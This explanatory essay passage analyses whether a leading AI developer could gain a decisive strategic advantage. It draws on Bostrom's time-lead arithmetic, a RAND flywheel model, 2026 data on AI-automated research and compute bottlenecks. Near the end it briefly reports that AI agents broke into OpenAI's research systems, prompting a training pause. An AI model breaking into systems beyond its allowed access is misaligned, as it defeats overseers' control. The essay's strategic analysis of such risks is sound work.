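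The argument depends on how long the transition takes compared with a typical time lead. If time leads follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the leader finishes before the runner-up begins is e^(−D/L), where D is the length of the transition and L is the average lead. The table compares Bostrom's Cold War average of 26 months with the two months typical of AI developers since 2024.

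| Length of transition | Average lead of 26 months | Average lead of 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 99% | 89% |
| One month | 96% | 61% |
| One year | 63% | 0.2% |
| Ten years | 1% | almost zero |

Leads between AI developers are so short that the transition would have to take less than about six weeks for the leader to have an even chance of completing it alone. Completing it alone may be a stricter test than necessary, because a runner-up that had only just begun might already be too far behind to resist.

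Paul Christiano replied that a leader could become far more productive and still be small compared with everyone else. In the 2014 discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, he considered a team with a budget of $1 billion. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. Budgets have grown since then, and a developer that spends $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive to match that team's output at 10,000 times.

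One reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing the world's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and unexpected change could create a decisive strategic advantage. If AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely and that a slow change of the same kind would matter much less.

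Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Grace argued that until then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader might therefore struggle to pull away until its models do most of the research that improves them.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

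A country could also become dominant more slowly, through economic growth that builds on itself. Davidson argued in 2025 that a faster-growing economy might achieve dominance through its size alone. In Sytsma's RAND model of this possibility, a decisive economic advantage exists when the gaps between a leading and a following economy in technology, hardware and deployment (how widely they use AI) reinforce one another so strongly that the follower cannot restore the balance in time without a large outside shock.

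The simplest version assumes plentiful hardware and investment that responds quickly to productivity. Once any head start has faded, two equations describe the gaps:

yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − c × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − k × deployment gap

Here β measures how much a developer learns from wider use, ρ measures how much better technology encourages wider use, and c and k measure how quickly the follower catches up. The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. If c and k are positive, the follower catches up only if

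c × k > β × ρ

Suppose both gaps are equal and the follower would close each by 20 percent a year if nothing widened it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap adds 10 percent a year to the other, so both shrink by 10 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.3, both gaps grow by 10 percent a year. Use improves the technology and better technology increases use, a loop Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

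A second loop can form when hardware is scarce. The leader spends part of its extra income on hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn more and earn more. If investment adjusts quickly, the gaps can grow without limit when β × μ > c × (j − μ), where μ measures how strongly extra income increases hardware and j is how quickly the follower catches up in hardware. With c and j at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, β has to be above 0.6. Doubling μ to 0.1 lowers that threshold to 0.2. A chip shortage slows everyone at first, but it can later protect the leader if the leader reinvests enough of its income.

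The third route is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it further. In the equations, c becomes negative, so the technology gap grows faster as it widens. In the simplest version, the follower then cannot catch up, even if β and ρ are small.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The gaps eventually closed in only about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. A longer head start made income gaps this large more common, but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. When investment responded quickly, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year head start.

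These percentages depend heavily on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. In about five out of eight runs, the assumed values made the technology gap self-reinforcing. About 78 percent of those runs produced a 100-fold income gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The upper end of the range also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, but in 2026 several companies are automating their research at once.

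The model has only one follower, so it cannot show whether adding rivals would help. It describes economies, which exchange people and ideas less freely than companies in the same city. It also assumes that catching up does not get proportionally easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap might level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

The simulations are more useful for comparing ways to stop a runaway lead. Sytsma tested a package of measures, including controls on advanced chips, that took effect once the leader had five times the follower's income. Without an intelligence explosion, a strong version of the package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it did so in only about 12 percent of such runs.

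### How much research does AI do in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI took over a much larger share of their research during 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI: four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Anthropic: AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

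The OpenAI figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), and the hours are the time a person would need. In October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). But over the previous six months, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

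In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, then had Claude study how staff did them and a separate Claude model rate how much of each kind of work AI did (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Claude did at least a collaborator's share in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

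If Claude finished its 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 35 percent faster. The actual speed-up could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it does.

Other evidence suggests a larger effect at Anthropic. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research in October. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that METR found the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled in a year on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. Staff said informally that AI tools had made them 12 times as productive. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to answer surveys like this accurately, so the measured doubling is better evidence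 than the 12-fold estimate.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google DeepMind credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

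Kavukcuoglu's remark and the report may both be right. AI could do a growing share of Google's research without raising the pace if improvements were also getting harder to find. Things may also have changed since October.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts are far too optimistic about real research. Naam compared the length of the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success inside each company to the length predicted from test scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. AI can therefore do very well on tests and still need a lot of help with research, so test scores are a poor guide to which developer will speed up most.

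Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's best public model in October. Anthropic should have pulled away by then if its pace doubled while Google's barely changed, but Google has far more computing power, which may have made up the difference. Anthropic went ahead again in November, but so far AI's help with research has not given any developer a lasting lead.

### Chips, experiments and leaks

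Even a developer with an unlimited supply of AI researchers has to test the ideas they produce. O'Shei points out that AI can write and debug code in hours instead of days, but that a test still needs chips, electricity and data. OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks, and says that computing power may become more important as other limits ease.

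Suppose a project takes 12 months, with six spent on thinking and coding and six on waiting for experiments. If the leader's AI makes thinking and coding 12 times as fast, the project takes six and a half months, so progress is 1.85 times as fast. Even if thinking and coding took no time, progress would only be twice as fast. A rival whose AI makes thinking and coding four times as fast would finish in seven and a half months. The leader's AI researchers are three times as fast as the rival's, but its projects take only 13 percent less time.

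Researchers disagree about how much experiments hold back AI research. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood interprets this as making staff about 40 times as fast, and thinks that about five times would be enough. If Redwood is right, experiments hold back research much less than Anthropic's estimate implies, and a developer with better AI researchers could gain ground faster.

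A shortage of chips helps whichever developer has the most of them, which isn't always the one with the best model. Having more chips also meets the condition for a growing time lead, because it lets a developer move faster than a rival with equally good models. But chips could equally help a well-supplied follower overtake the leader. Developers seldom leave chips idle. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August for security reasons, the computing power it gave to such models fell by 59 percent in a week, and other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power.

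Leaks limit the time lead more directly. If rivals can obtain and use the leader's latest methods within two months, and have the chips to do so, they can never fall much more than two months behind. But if capability doubles every month, even a two-month lead is a fourfold advantage in capability. If leaks speed up much less than research, as Kokotajlo expected, they will keep the time lead short but do little to stop the capability lead from growing.

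### What is a lead good for?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern considers what would happen if the United States built AI as capable as people a year, or at most two, before China. China would then know that it could be done and might be able to copy or steal part of the method, so it would start racing too. Gwern argues that the United States would gain little by winning unless it used its lead to stop China from catching up.

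Gwern considers four options for the United States: using its AI to sabotage Chinese projects, bombing them, selling China access to the AI in return for slowing down, or simply enjoying a year of economic growth above 10 percent. Sabotage and bombing risk war, a deal needs China's consent, and a year of growth does not stop a rival. Gwern does not accept "ask the AI for a plan", because the AI might only propose things that people have already refused to do. For example, the mathematician John von Neumann's proposal to bomb Moscow could in theory have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States was never going to carry it out.

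Whether the leader can pull away depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every year, a one-year lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable, which may not be enough to stop a determined rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes it about 4,000 times as capable, and ways of stopping rivals that look hopeless today might work. The leader would still have to decide to use them, and would have little time to plan if the acceleration came as a surprise.

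Companies have fewer options than governments, since they cannot legally sabotage a competitor. They can use a lead to sign up customers and order more chips, which may help them keep it. They can also give up some of it to work on safety. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that AI agents had broken into its research systems. A two-week pause uses up about a sixth of a three-month lead. It reduces the leader's advantage from 19 percent to about 16 percent if capability doubles every year, and from eightfold to a little under sixfold if capability doubles every month.
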